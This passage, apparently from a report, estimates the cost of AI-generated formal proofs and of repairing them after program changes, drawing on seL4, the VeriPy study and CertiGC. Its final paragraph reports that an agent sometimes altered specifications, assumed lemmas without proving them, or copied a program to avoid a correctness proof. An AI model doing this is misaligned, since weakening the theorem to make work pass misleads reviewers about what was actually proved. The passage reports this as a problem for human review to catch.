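The example holds only for benchmark-sized functions like those in Yao's experiments. To get 10,000 proofs at a pass rate of 60.3%, the user would have to supply about 16,600 specifications and find another solution for the 6,600 that the model fails to prove. Checking the 10,000 successful specifications would add $10,000, at the $1 each estimated earlier.

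For a program that changes, seL4 gives some idea of r and c for human experts:

| Change | Writing it | Restoring the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones | 1 day | Less than about a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Not reported | About 1 person-year |

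The last row shows that the amount of changed code can be a poor predictor of the effort needed to repair a proof. Adding reply capabilities, which are single-use permissions that let a program answer a message, changed less than 5% of the code. But the kernel now had to create and delete permissions in places where its invariants had ruled this out, and repairing the proof took about 17% of the original proof effort.

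A verified program should need fewer changes. Klein and colleagues point out that the kernel no longer needs fixes for implementation bugs. Errors in the specification or in parts the proof does not cover can still require changes.

An existing proof can also reduce the work needed for later proofs. The team had already proved that the C code matches a simpler model of the kernel, so it could use the model to prove that programs can't change data without permission. The later proof took 7.4 person-months, and Klein and colleagues estimate that proving this directly about the code would have taken about ten times as much work.

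### Repairing a proof after a change

The fraction f in the example depends on how much an agent can save by starting from the old proof. *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (Lwin, 2026) tested this on small Python functions using GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model. VeriPy translates annotated Python into Dafny or Lean for checking.

An agent wrote 12 updates to six verified components, whose original functions had 5 to 17 lines of code. GPT-6 Astra then had up to three responses to prove that each new version met its specification and behaved like the old one. Lwin ran each update four times. In two of the runs the model received the old annotations and helper lemmas, and in the other two it had to write new ones.

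| Result | With the old proof | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Proved on the first response | 12 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Proved within three responses | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Responses used on the 10 pairs that both proved | 12 | 16 |

The difference in the number of finished proofs came entirely from one component, which uses regular expressions (patterns for matching text). Its old proof happened to show the model how to use VeriPy's regular-expression library. When Lwin gave the model this information both with and without the old proof, the model finished the proof in one response in every trial.

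The five updates that failed under both conditions all ran into type errors or unsupported Python features. With the old proof, GPT-6 Astra therefore succeeded on every update that VeriPy could handle. These functions may have been too easy to show how much an old proof helps.

If the number of responses is a fair measure of cost, f is about 12/16, or 0.75, and the program with 100 changes would cost about $20. This estimate is weak because it comes from ten pairs of short runs, and because counting responses ignores the extra length of prompts that include an old proof. Lwin also tried to test updates from the projects' real histories, but none of those trials produced a proof.

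Repairing a broken proof can require a much smaller change than writing a new one. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, many of the proofs broken by a change in program structure needed only one name changed. The share of proofs that break is therefore a poor estimate of the compute needed to repair them. A developer could save most of that compute by trying simple edits before asking a model for a new proof.

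Changes that break an invariant are harder. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes one in a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory no longer in use. The original proof did not allow programs to update existing objects. Such updates can make an older object point to a newer one, which the collector's invariant had excluded. OpenAI's Codex helped repair the proof and its underlying model under human supervision. This shows that an agent can help with a difficult repair, but not how the cost compares with that of a new proof.

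Spiwack found agents effective at updating every proof affected by a small code change, which people find slow and unpleasant. There is still no repository-level measurement of how often this works or what it costs. In Vero, each agent starts without an earlier proof, and Ye and colleagues leave maintenance tasks for future work.

Upkeep also takes some human work, because someone has to check that the agent repaired the proof without weakening the theorem. Spiwack's agent sometimes altered the specification or assumed lemmas without proving them, and once it copied the whole program to avoid proving that a rewrite was correct. Spiwack recommends keeping the most important statements apart from the long proofs, so that a reviewer can easily see when one of those statements changes.
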